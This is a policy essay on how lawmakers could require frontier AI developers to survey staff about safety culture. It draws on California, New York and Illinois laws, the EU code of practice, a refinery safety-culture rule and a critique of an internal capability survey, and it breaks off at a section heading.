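# Designing a Mandatory Staff Survey for Frontier AI Developers

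## What a mandated staff survey is and what the law now requires

A mandated staff survey is a questionnaire that the law requires a company to give its own workforce, on terms the company does not choose. In artificial intelligence, it would go to the people who build and test the most capable models. It would cover how their employer treats safety, such as whether staff can object to a release and what happens to those who do. As of December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to require such a survey. The closest text is a single example in a voluntary European code of practice. A survey would add to existing duties under American state laws, which require the same companies to publish safety plans, take anonymous reports from some staff and, in Illinois from 2028, undergo an outside audit.

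### The terms

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators identify such companies by computing power and revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a database copy of the Californian statute, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois use nearly the same thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the three states. The European Union's computing threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, according to Kodama and Chen's *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), a guide for staff at AI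 companies.

Safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats safety when it conflicts with other aims, such as a launch date. Safety climate is what staff say about those habits and priorities at a given time, and it is the part a survey can measure. Climate can look better or worse than the underlying culture. Staff at a company that has never had to delay a product for safety reasons may sincerely give very positive answers because they have not yet seen its priorities tested. An unpopular reorganisation might make answers more negative at a company whose engineers would stop a dangerous release.

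Culture matters because it affects whether other rules work. The post introducing the preprint *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* argues that where people do not care about safety, "most safety measures turn into box-ticking", as when car companies cheated on emissions tests, but that audits and standards can help people who do care.

A survey law would have to settle several parts. The staff in scope are all the employees and contractors the company must invite to answer. The survey operator sends out the questionnaire and holds the individual answers. Core questions have the same wording at every company and in every round so that results can be compared. The response rate is the share of staff in scope who answer. In an anonymous survey nobody can link an answer to a person, while in a confidential one the operator can but must not disclose the link. A minimum group size keeps the operator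 from reporting results for a team so small that colleagues could guess who wrote what. A trigger is a rule, fixed in advance, that the regulator uses to decide which results call for follow-up.

### What staff can see

Outside evaluators can test a model and read a company's documents, but they will rarely learn that the internal test team ran out of time before a launch, or that a manager asked someone to soften a finding. Staff know such things, at least about their own part of the company.

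Existing outside assessments of AI companies have this limit. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) contains companies' answers about their whistleblowing policies, including whether a policy allows anonymous reports and which channels contractors cannot use. Companies can answer these questions accurately, and the answers are useful. But an anonymous channel is of little use if staff believe management will work out who wrote a report, and finding out whether they believe this requires asking them.

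Whistleblowers supply some of the missing knowledge. They can hand over documents and describe a particular event, which tick-box answers can't match. But a lack of reports is hard to interpret. If a company receives no internal reports in a year, perhaps nothing went wrong, or perhaps everyone who saw something kept quiet. SB 53 requires California's attorney general to produce a yearly report, starting in January 2027, with aggregated information about reports made by AI company staff. A low count will be ambiguous for the same reason. A survey operator asks everyone the same question, including people who would never file a report, and so can count concerns that were never reported.

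A hypothetical company, also used in all later calculations, shows the difference. It has 1,200 staff in scope, and 840 of them respond, a response rate of 70%. Of the respondents, 30% say that they held back a safety concern in the past year. That makes 252 people whose concerns no reporting channel would have picked up. If none of the 360 staff who did not respond held back a concern, the share across the whole workforce is 252 out of 1,200, or 21%. If all of them did, it is 612 out of 1,200, or 51%. The range is wide and assumes that respondents told the truth, but even 21% would be worth a regulator's attention.

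An open letter does not allow such a calculation. On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for a pause now. Employees who did not sign may have disagreed, been afraid, or received the message during a holiday, so the number of signatories gives no reliable information about them. At some companies, employees may even have felt pressure to sign, since Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed and both companies officially endorsed the letter. The letter was also about national policy, so a regulator cannot learn from a signature whether the signatory's own team skips safety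 checks.

The same problem affects less formal evidence. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) covered a government-commissioned report on safety worries among workers at leading AI companies. The report's co-author called the level of concern "difficult to overstate". That may well have been right, but it is hard to check without a known group of people who all received the same question, and even harder to compare with the following year.

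Many survey respondents will know little about the most sensitive projects, and an inspector cannot tell from a percentage which model to examine or which meeting to ask about. A regulator would still need whistleblowers for these details.

### Current law in the United States

Three states have passed laws aimed specifically at frontier AI developers.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Internal reporting | Outside audit | Staff survey |
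|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Anonymous channel for certain risk staff at large developers | Not required | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | No whistleblower provisions | Not required | No section on one |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Anonymous channel for covered employees at large developers | Yearly, from January 1, 2028 | None in the audit, incident-reporting or whistleblower sections |

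California's anonymous reporting channel covers only some of a developer's staff. SB 53 defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", which probably leaves out many of the engineers who train the models. A large developer must let covered employees report anonymously if they believe in good faith that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the act. The developer must give the person who made the report monthly updates. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter, except with those a report accuses.

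Other staff have narrower protection. Kodama and Chen point out that any employee based in California may report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law, including SB 53. This protection does not cover reports of dangers that break no law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill, would protect disclosures of substantial and specific dangers to public safety even where the whistleblower cannot point to a violation, according to the Institute for Law & AI, which judged the bill favourably. The bill would help people who come forward, but it would not show how many others stay silent.

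SB 53 does allow a company to bind itself to survey its staff. Every large developer must publish a frontier AI framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk and covers, among other topics, internal governance. A developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so a company that wrote an annual staff survey into its framework would be legally bound to run it. The company could later end that obligation by removing the survey from the framework, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

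An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act barred large developers from retaliating against employees who disclosed AI risks and provided for an audit report, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the final law has no whistleblower provisions or audit requirement. None of the ten section headings in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) concerns surveys. Pozza, Scott and White note that the law requires developers to disclose incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

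Illinois went furthest with SB 315, which passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*), and which the governor signed on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies it as the first state law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier AI. SB 315 also provides for an anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person reporting and quarterly summaries for directors. California's SB 53 already contains the same channel in almost the same words, so Davis Wright Tremaine is mistaken in presenting it as an advance on California.

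The audit is the main new requirement, and of all the American duties it comes closest to addressing safety culture. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* requires a large developer to hire an auditor each year. The developer may not have a financial interest in the auditor or tie payment to the result. The auditor must report on whether the company has substantially complied with the law's requirements on frameworks and transparency. The report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has named and empowered senior people to carry them out. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

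An auditor could survey employees as part of this work, since the law leaves much of the method to professional standards and requires only that the report describe it. But the audit provisions grant access to "all materials reasonably necessary" and contain no clause on access to staff. Auditors at different companies would also be unlikely to ask the same questions, so their results could not be compared.

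### Measure 8.3 of the EU code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI mentions surveys. The code is voluntary, but in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* the European Commission describes it as a tool companies can use to show that they comply with a binding law, the EU AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the one that mentions surveys. Meta declined to sign. Kodama and Chen explain that companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means and may receive more requests for information.

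The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) commits signatories in Measure 8.3 to "promote a healthy risk culture" and lists seven "examples of indicators" of one. The fourth is that "anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks", know the channels for doing so, and understand the company's safety framework. Other indicators include leaders who explain the framework to staff and internal reporting channels that people use.

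The commitment is to the culture, and a survey is one possible sign of it. The drafters joined the list with "and/or", so a company can rely on other indicators and never survey its staff. A good survey result would not create a presumption of compliance, because Measure 8.3 sets no conditions for one, unlike Measure 8.1 on the allocation of responsibilities.

The indicator also describes a favourable finding, which is an odd basis for a reporting system. A company whose survey went badly would lack one indicator out of seven, and Measure 8.3 would not require it to tell the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these developers. A signatory that cited its survey as proof of a healthy culture might have to produce it, because the code elsewhere requires companies to keep evidence of their risk-management measures in case the AI Office requests it. The measure does not specify who should run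 the survey, how often, with what questions or with what response rate.

Kodama and Chen write that signatories "are required" to allow open challenge of risk decisions, maintain working channels for concerns and give risk staff independence. The wording of Measure 8.3 is weaker, because these too are only among its examples. Their summary of the measure omits surveys, which is probably fair given how little weight the code gives them.

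### Where the proposal came from

The idea of surveying AI company staff about safety and publishing the answers seems to have entered online discussion among AI safety researchers around the spring of 2024. On April 30 of that year, Zach Stein-Perlman introduced AI Lab Watch, a project that scored AI companies on their safety practices. Such scoring raises the question of what a company could publish to show that its safety culture is adequate. One brainstormed list included anonymous surveys of employee attitudes, along with financial rewards for whistleblowers and regular figures on the computing power that safety teams receive. The survey suggestion did not include a questionnaire or specify who would run the survey, and it relied on companies to act voluntarily.

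Later initiatives adopted parts of it. The EU code, published in July 2025, mentions anonymous surveys but does not ask companies to publish them. xAI's risk management framework provides for a survey of employees' forecasts of AI progress, such as future capabilities and benchmark results, which would reveal nothing about safety culture. AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, runs a voluntary survey of staff at several frontier companies but does not compare or rank the companies.

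No published bill or policy paper appears to propose a compulsory staff survey for AI developers. A legislator who wanted one would have model clauses for defining the companies, protecting people who report and appointing auditors, but would have to draft the survey provisions from scratch.

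## Setting the survey's purpose, legal duty and coverage

A legislator might want a staff survey to get companies to correct their own faults, to inform the public about how companies treat safety, or to help a regulator decide where to inspect. One questionnaire can serve all three purposes to some extent, but each calls for a different design. If the statute does not rank them, the survey operator will have to settle the conflicts later, probably under pressure from the companies.

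### What each purpose requires

| Purpose | Who needs the results | Detail needed | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping the company correct itself | Managers and directors | Results by team, with written comments | Unnecessary, and may make answers more guarded |
| Informing the public | Customers, investors, job applicants | A few company-wide figures | Essential |
| Directing inspections | The regulator | Results by team and topic | Unnecessary |

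The purposes conflict most over candour. An engineer who wants more time for testing has a reason to be frank if only the company's directors will read the results and her manager can't work out what she wrote. If newspapers will print the score, she also has reasons to hold back. Many employees of AI companies own shares in them, so a bad score could cost respondents money. It could also help a competitor they think is less careful. Publication could also lower scores, if people who oppose a release mark everything down to get a headline. The prospect of an inspection could distort answers too, since some staff would welcome a visit from the regulator and others would give more favourable answers to spare their team weeks of interviews. How large any of these effects would be at an AI company is unknown.

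The purposes also conflict in how much detail they require. At the example company, 30% of respondents held back a safety concern. The share was the same in the safety group, where 42 of 60 people answered. A public comparison needs only the company-wide figure, but an inspector also needs the safety group's. Directors trying to fix the problem would want to know which teams the 13 or so people in the safety group who held back a concern belong to, and that could easily expose them.

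The strongest case is for putting inspection first. A company can already survey its own staff without a law, but it has an incentive to keep embarrassing results private. Only a legal duty can reliably get the answers to someone with the power to act on them. Putting inspection first also leaves more options open, because a regulator that holds detailed results can later publish a few figures or return some findings to the company, but nobody can withdraw detailed results once they are published.

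### Four legal routes

Only a new statute can settle everything at once, including penalties, the operator's powers and protection for respondents. But a bill can lose major provisions before it becomes law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill as it stood in July 2025, describes committee amendments that would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, a delay meant to give a young auditing industry time to grow. The final law did not include the audit requirement.

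A regulator could instead add a survey by rule, if an existing law gives it enough power. Such powers can be narrow. The July 2025 version of SB 53 let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, but not to include smaller developers or those well behind the frontier. Because this power covered only which companies had duties, the attorney general could not have used it to add a new duty such as a survey.

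A third route is through mandatory audits, which Illinois will require from 2028. The state legislature could amend the law so that auditors must put a fixed set of questions to staff and send the results to the regulator. The auditor would already be inside the company, with a deadline and a duty to report. However, the company hires and pays the auditor, and the audit mainly tests whether the company followed its own framework. Staff might have serious worries that no framework mentions, so the audit criteria would need to state that the survey is not just evidence of compliance.

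Finally, an industry standards body could make a survey a condition of membership or certification. The body could act quickly and across borders. A company could not easily object on free speech grounds, because the First Amendment restrains governments, not private associations. But members can leave the body, and they usually fund it.

The nearest US equivalent is the White House accord of September 2026. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and, by January 31, 2027, to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee on compliance. The standards concern technical safety controls, so a staff survey would not fit naturally among them, though a board committee could commission one. The pledges are voluntary,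 and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed the EU code of practice, are not among the six.

A short statute that creates the duty and lets the regulator set the questions by rule looks like the best of these options. If such a statute lacks the political support to pass, an audit criterion would be a reasonable second choice because it is at least enforceable.

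### California's refinery rule

California already requires oil refineries to assess their safety culture, under section 5189.1 of Title 8 of the state's regulations, which took effect on October 1, 2017. The section, published by the California Department of Industrial Relations as *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*, defines process safety culture as the group values and behaviours that show whether everyone, from leaders down, is committed to putting process safety ahead of "competing goals". Lawmakers would want to know much the same about AI developers, with product launches as the competing goal.

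The duty falls on the employer. A team designs and carries out the assessment, and it must include someone who knows refinery operations and at least one employee representative. It must also consult a person with expertise in assessing safety culture in the industry. The team has to evaluate how well four things work:

- the programme for reporting hazards;
- the employer's response to those reports;
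- procedures to ensure that bonus schemes do not discourage reporting;
- procedures to ensure that safety keeps its priority during upsets and emergencies.

All four have fairly direct equivalents at an AI company. The one on bonuses is easy to overlook, and a survey could ask whether pay or promotion depends on shipping a model on time.

The rule gives employees more than one seat on the team. The employer must write a participation plan in consultation with staff. Unions may choose who takes part, and refineries without a union must work out a selection procedure with employees. Staff and their representatives can see the documents the employer produces under the rule, even those that may contain trade secrets, but the employer may require a confidentiality agreement.

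The rule also sets deadlines. Refineries covered from the start had 18 months, until April 2019, to complete their first assessment and report, and refineries must repeat the exercise at least every five years. The team has 90 days after an assessment to write its report, which the refinery manager must sign. Employees and participating contractors must receive the report within 60 days, and those contractors have 14 days to pass it on to their own staff. The employer must carry out corrective actions within 24 months of the report. Within three years of the report, the team checks whether each action worked, and the employer then has up to six months to repair any that did not. Correcting a failed fix could therefore take until almost four years after the original assessment. That might suit a refinery, but an AI company could release several generations of models in that time.

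Insurance Journal (2017) described the aim of the assessments as understanding the attitudes, beliefs, perceptions and values that employees share about safety. The rule does not require a survey. The assessment team can rely on interviews or documents instead, but its report must state which methods it used. Results from two refineries may therefore not be comparable. The state can obtain the reports on request, but the culture provisions do not require employers to send them in or publish them. Of the three purposes, the rule mainly serves self-correction and, to a much lesser extent, inspection.

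The evidence that it worked is weak. The California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) reports "significant improvements in safety performance" at refineries after they came into compliance, but adds that significant upsets continue. The board is judging its own regulation. The regulation also introduced hazard analyses, root-cause investigations and much else, so these improvements don't show how much the culture assessments contributed.

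The precedent also met industry resistance, and the Western States Petroleum Association, a trade group, went to court in 2019. In its *Notice of Proposed Action* (2026), the California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board proposed changing several definitions, including that of an employee representative. Comments closed on January 15, 2026, and a California Department of Industrial Relations rulemaking page listed no effective date. Drafters should expect similar fights over who speaks for staff at AI companies, where unions are rare.

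An AI law could copy the rule's team, four topics and chain of deadlines, but would have to add the fixed questions and the automatic delivery to a regulator. The legal basis would be harder to copy because the board adopted the rule under its powers in California's Labor Code. The rule's stated purpose includes protecting employees from hazards at work, while the main worry about frontier AI is harm to the public.

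### Duties the statute must state

The operator needs a complete list of the staff in scope. Otherwise, a company could leave out a troublesome team without lowering the response rate. The list should contain only each person's work contact details, team, location, start date and type of contract. A senior officer should certify it, as the refinery manager signs the culture reports, and the regulator should be able to compare it with payroll records and access logs.

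Respondents also need paid time to complete the survey. A 20-minute questionnaire would take 400 working hours if all 1,200 people at the example company answered, which is trivial for a business with over $500 million in revenue. Contractors are harder to accommodate because an agency may pay them by the task, so the developer should have to cover their time.

The statute should define the coaching it bans. Managers should be free to remind staff that the survey is open, but not to suggest answers, warn that poor results will delay a launch, ask who has responded, or tie anyone's bonus to the scores. The statute should not require a company to reach a minimum response rate, because that would give managers an excuse to pressure staff. The company's duty should be to invite everyone and not interfere with their responses.

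Existing law on retaliation would leave some survey answers unprotected. Kodama and Chen list the recipients to whom covered employees in California may safely report a catastrophic danger: the attorney general, federal authorities, a person with authority over them, or a covered colleague who can investigate. The list does not include a university or polling firm running a survey. The broader protection for all California-based employees covers only suspected breaches of the law, and an employee who answers that testing felt rushed may not suspect one. The survey statute should protect any answer given to the operator and the choice not to answer, and should override confidentiality agreements to that extent.

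Individuals must be free to refuse the whole survey or any question in it. Forcing them to answer would raise its own free speech problems, and those afraid to answer would choose the safest option. A false "no" is worse than a blank because the operator can count blanks.

### Legal limits in the United States

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. The leading test for AI is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to disclose information about their training data. The trial court refused to suspend the law. As the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) explains, the court decided that AB 2013 probably compels only commercial speech, because the information helps people decide whether to use a model. Commercial speech gets weaker protection.

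Although the state won this ruling, the judge saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, and reviewed the law more strictly than courts usually review disclosure rules, according to Lawfare. The appeal was before the Ninth Circuit in July 2026, when the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) announced a brief arguing that the public needs more transparency about these systems. In commentary on the case, the Institute for Law & AI warns that drafting choices "matter more than many policymakers assume".

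A staff survey would be easier to defend than AB 2013 in that much of it does not compel the company to say anything. The company provides a staff list and allows its staff time, and they answer voluntarily. But the survey would be harder to defend in another respect, because the trial court's reasoning depended on customers, and the share of engineers who held back a concern is less obviously information about a product than the contents of a training set. The legal risk is greatest if the statute makes the company publish the results itself or describe its own culture in words the state has chosen. A regulator would avoid most of that risk by publishing the figures in its own name. Counts of answers are also safer than a grade such as "poor safety culture", which a company could fairly call an opinion.

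The Paperwork Reduction Act would apply to a survey run by a federal agency but not one run by a state. A federal agency that wants to put the same questions to ten or more people must normally invite public comment twice, for 60 days and then 30, and get approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. Approval lasts at most three years. Hiring a contractor to send the questionnaire does not avoid the process. If the agency skips it, nobody can be penalised for failing to respond. Congress should at least consider exempting the survey by statute, because the budget office answers to the president and could otherwise hold up a question it disliked.

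The larger uncertainty for a state is federal preemption, which means that federal law overrides state law. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed any act that displaces state laws on frontier AI, but several proposals would:

- A House discussion draft in June would have blocked state laws for three years, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
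- The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would set uniform national standards for transparency, independent audits and incident reporting, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).
- Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would override state AI laws while giving the federal government power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

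The FRONTIER Act could leave staff with much less protection. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill would preempt state safeguards while giving whistleblowers no way to report violations of the new federal rules. A survey clause would fit well alongside the audits in such a bill and would partly make up for the missing reporting channel.

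The executive branch has also acted, but with less legal effect so far. The Justice Department has set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws, but Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* points out that creating it does not in itself displace any of them. In April 2026 the department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI law. Officials quoted in Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) complained that the law forces diversity ideology into AI products, a complaint that would not apply to a staff survey. The Commerce Department was supposed to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws by March 11, but had not done so when Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* was written.

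A state that legislates now should make the survey clause severable, so that it survives if a court strikes down other parts of the law. The state could also place the survey duty in its labour code. A federal clause aimed at laws on AI development might then not apply to it, though this would depend entirely on the final wording.

### Legal limits in the European Union

In Europe the main constraint is data protection. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any data that can be linked to a person, including the staff list and the answers to a confidential survey, but not truly anonymous answers. Consent is a weak legal basis at work, because employees may not feel free to refuse their employer. A statutory duty is a much better basis, because the company may then share the list to comply with the law, and a public body may process the answers as part of its official task. The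 statute should name its purposes precisely, since the GDPR restricts later use of the data for other purposes. Sending the list to an operator in the United States would need further safeguards. Written comments may also reveal someone's health or union membership, which the GDPR protects more strictly.

Works councils, the elected bodies that represent staff in many European companies, may also have a say. German law requires a works council's consent to staff questionnaires. It is less clear whether that requirement would cover an anonymous survey whose text the law has already fixed, and a drafter should settle this in the statute. Consulting the councils is sensible either way, because staff may trust an invitation more if their representatives support it. The survey could go out with the company's annual notice to workers about its whistleblower policy, which is another of the indicators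 in Measure 8.3 of the EU code.

### Staff in scope

The simplest way to decide which companies must take part is to reuse the thresholds in the state laws. Under the July 2025 version of SB 53, the attorney general was to prefer definitions that a company can apply before it starts training and that outsiders can verify. Computing power and revenue meet both criteria fairly well. The revenue threshold also suits a survey because a company with more than $500 million in revenue will usually have enough staff to report results without exposing individuals. The thresholds could miss a developer that reaches the frontier with less computing power, so the regulator should be able to add such a company by name if it gives reasons.

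Coverage is harder to set for large groups. Google employs far more people than work on its frontier models, and surveying all of them would obscure the answers of those who do. Suppose a group has 20,000 staff, of whom 1,200 work on frontier AI, and everyone responds. If 30% of the frontier staff and 2% of the others had held back a safety concern, the group-wide figure would be 3.7%, which would not alarm a regulator.

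If the survey were limited to a named division, the company could change who is covered by redrawing its divisions. The statute should define staff in scope by their work, as everyone who helped to train, test, secure or release a covered model in the past year, and the managers above them, up to the executives who approve releases. The refinery rule similarly covers the processes that handle dangerous materials and leaves out offices and warehouses.

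The survey should cover contractors who do this work. External testers and security specialists may see problems that employees have stopped noticing, and they are easier to dismiss than employees. The refinery rule gives contractors' employees the same right to report hazards anonymously as the refinery's own employees. It is less clear whether to include people who label data through an outside platform, because there may be thousands of them and most could not answer a question about release decisions. A workable test is whether the person had access to the developer's internal systems for at least 30 days. Contractors' results should be reported separately from employees'.

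The survey should also cover foreign offices, since a model trained in California may be safety-tested in London. A state can require a company under its jurisdiction to invite staff abroad, but it will struggle to protect them from retaliation there, and local privacy law will still apply. The invitation should state both facts. If a company believes that foreign law forbids it to include an office, it should have to explain why in writing, and that office's staff should still count as non-respondents.

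People who left in the past year may have the most to tell. Some will have resigned over safety, and their absence makes the results from current staff look better. Former staff have less to fear from a manager, though they may still hold shares or have signed agreements not to criticise the company. They may also have grudges. The operator should invite them but leave them out of the main figures and the response rate.

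### Why the response rate matters

The example company's true share of people who held back a concern lies between 21% and 51%, and a general formula shows where that range comes from. Let r be the response rate, p the share of respondents who held back a concern, and q the unknown share among everyone else. The true share is r × p + (1 − r) × q. Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, the width of the range is always 1 − r, the share of staff who did not respond. With p at 30%, the possibilities are:

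| Response rate | Lowest possible true share | Highest possible true share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 65% |
| 70% | 21% | 51% |
| 90% | 27% | 37% |

The real figure could be above 30% if people who fear retaliation avoided the survey, or below it if contented people didn't bother to respond.

Nonresponse makes comparisons between companies even less reliable. One company is certainly worse than another only if the lowest possible share of its staff who held back a concern exceeds the other's highest possible share. When both have the same response rate, r, the gap between their respondents must be larger than (1 − r) / r, which is 43 percentage points at a 70% response rate and 11 at 90%. If 30% of respondents at one company and 50% at another held back a concern, a league table based on those figures could have the order backwards at a 70% response rate. The same is true of comparisons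 between one company's results in two different years.

These are worst-case ranges, and the operator can narrow them by following up with a random sample of the people who did not answer. Suppose it picks 60 of the 360 at the example company and persuades 40 of them to respond, of whom 16 held back a concern. Since the other 20 may or may not have done so, the total among the 60 is between 16 and 36, or 27% to 60%. If the 60 are typical of the 360, the range for the whole company shrinks to between 29% and 39%, before allowing for chance in who was picked. To follow up this way, the operator must know who has responded, but it need not know what they answered.

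The same arithmetic applies to the choice between inviting everyone and inviting only a sample. A random sample of 300 people with a 90% response rate would put the company-wide share between about 23% and 42%, after allowing for sampling error. Inviting all 1,200 and hearing from 70% would give a wider range. An operator with a small budget might reasonably prefer to invite 300 people and follow up repeatedly with those who don't respond.

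But a sample of 300 would include only about 15 members of the 60-person safety group, too few to guide an inspector and perhaps too few to report at all. It would also exclude most of the people who might have something to report, and whether someone who knows of a serious problem receives the questionnaire should not depend on chance. Since inspection is the main purpose, the statute should require an invitation to everyone in scope and fund follow-up with a random selection of those who do not respond.

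## Choosing who runs the survey

Whoever runs the survey makes many small decisions that outsiders never see, such as how to count someone who skipped half the questions. A company running its own survey could settle every doubtful case in its own favour without breaking a rule, and perhaps without noticing.

The table compares six possible operators, assuming that the statute names the operator and settles nothing else.

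| Operator | Who holds individual answers | Who can alter the questionnaire | Who pays | Expertise it may lack | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Its own personnel or safety staff | The company | The company | Survey design | Staff give guarded answers, and the company resolves doubtful cases in its own favour |
| A survey firm the company hires | The firm, unless its contract lets the company see them | The company, as client | The company | AI development | The firm softens questions or findings to keep the client |
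| The company's safety auditor | The auditor | The auditor, within a scope agreed with the company | The company | Survey design | Auditors at different companies ask different questions |
| The regulator | The regulator | The regulator | Taxpayers | Possibly both | Staff fear that an answer will start an investigation |
| An industry body | The body | Its member companies | Its members | Little, if members lend staff | Members weaken the survey or leave |
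| A statistical agency or university | The agency or university | The agency or university | Taxpayers or a grant | AI development | Results arrive late, or the university depends on AI companies for research money |

A legislator can change much of this. If the regulator sets the core questions, no operator can drop an awkward one. Companies can also pay for the survey through a levy, without choosing the operator. A legislator will find it harder to change what staff believe about who will read their answers, or to remove an operator's own interest in the result.

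### A company surveying its own staff

Anthropic provides the best-documented case of a frontier AI developer relying on a survey of its own staff. The survey measured what a model could do rather than safety culture, but Anthropic's choices in running it would matter just as much in a culture survey.

In early 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. Its models did too well on most of its automated tests for the results to answer this, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important survey question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and the software around it. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examines the survey.

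Five of the 16 at first gave answers other than the lowest option. Anthropic followed up with those five in direct messages, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had lowered their estimates on reflection. But one of the five never directly answered the question. METR (2026), summarising its original review, objected that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a negative one.

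The lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", was also very broad. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, they would all have ticked it, and Anthropic could have reported the same result. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

The survey's wording suggested which answer Anthropic expected. Anthropic named the survey after ASL-4, a stricter level in its safety scheme, and told respondents at the start that their answers would help rule that level in or out. It put the key question in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this framing could lead people to understate what the model could do.

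METR rated the coarse answer options as a significant issue. It gave the same rating to its doubt, based on its own trials with software developers, that employees can accurately judge AI's effects on their work. It rated the follow-ups, the wording and the small sample as minor issues.

METR had no reason to expect that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five in the follow-ups, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*, was more critical and saw "clear potential for groupthink and professional/social pressure". His worry about the method is fair, but neither source gives evidence that any of the five felt pressured.

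METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk of this model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. But it relied on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

METR expected Anthropic to correct that report by stating that a respondent had never answered directly and by restoring the word "modest", which Anthropic had left out when it described the software improvements. For future surveys, METR recommended a larger sample, more neutral wording and a better description of how long each person had used the model.

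Some of this criticism was possible because Anthropic had disclosed the five initial answers in its system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, and had given METR the questions. A company with something to hide could have published only the final result.

One-sided follow-up could do more damage in a culture survey. Suppose the example company contacted only the 252 respondents who said they had held back a safety concern, and 50 of them withdrew the answer. The reported share would fall from 30% to 24%. Even if those 50 had misread the question, the new figure could be too low. If 59 of the 588 other respondents had also held back a concern but misread the question, correcting everyone's mistakes would give 261 people, or 31%. The messages would also show staff that the company knew who had given the unwelcome answers. An operator should test the questions before the survey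 to find confusing ones, and should not try to correct the answers afterwards.

### Operators the company hires

A survey firm would avoid some of these mistakes. It would be unlikely to give a questionnaire a leading title, and it could keep individual answers away from managers. But the company would still be the client, so it could ask for a gentler question or for a breakdown detailed enough to identify respondents, and a firm that refused might lose the next contract. The firm would also know little about AI development at first. It might ask whether testing finished before a model's public launch and miss that staff had already been using the model internally for two months.

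Most of the commercial pressure disappears if the regulator chooses the survey firm and signs the contract while the company only pays. The firm should send its results to the company and the regulator on the same day, so that neither can ask for changes before the other sees them.

The company's safety auditor could compare what staff say with the company's records. If 30% of the safety group had held back a concern and the internal channel had received no reports, the auditor would see both facts and could ask why. The Illinois law and the White House accord will bring auditors into these companies anyway.

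However, an auditor that has already approved a company's internal controls has a reason to play down survey results suggesting that those controls don't work. Staff may also doubt that the auditor is independent of management, particularly if managers choose whom it meets. It makes more sense to give auditors the results than to have them run the survey.

### An outsider without a staff list

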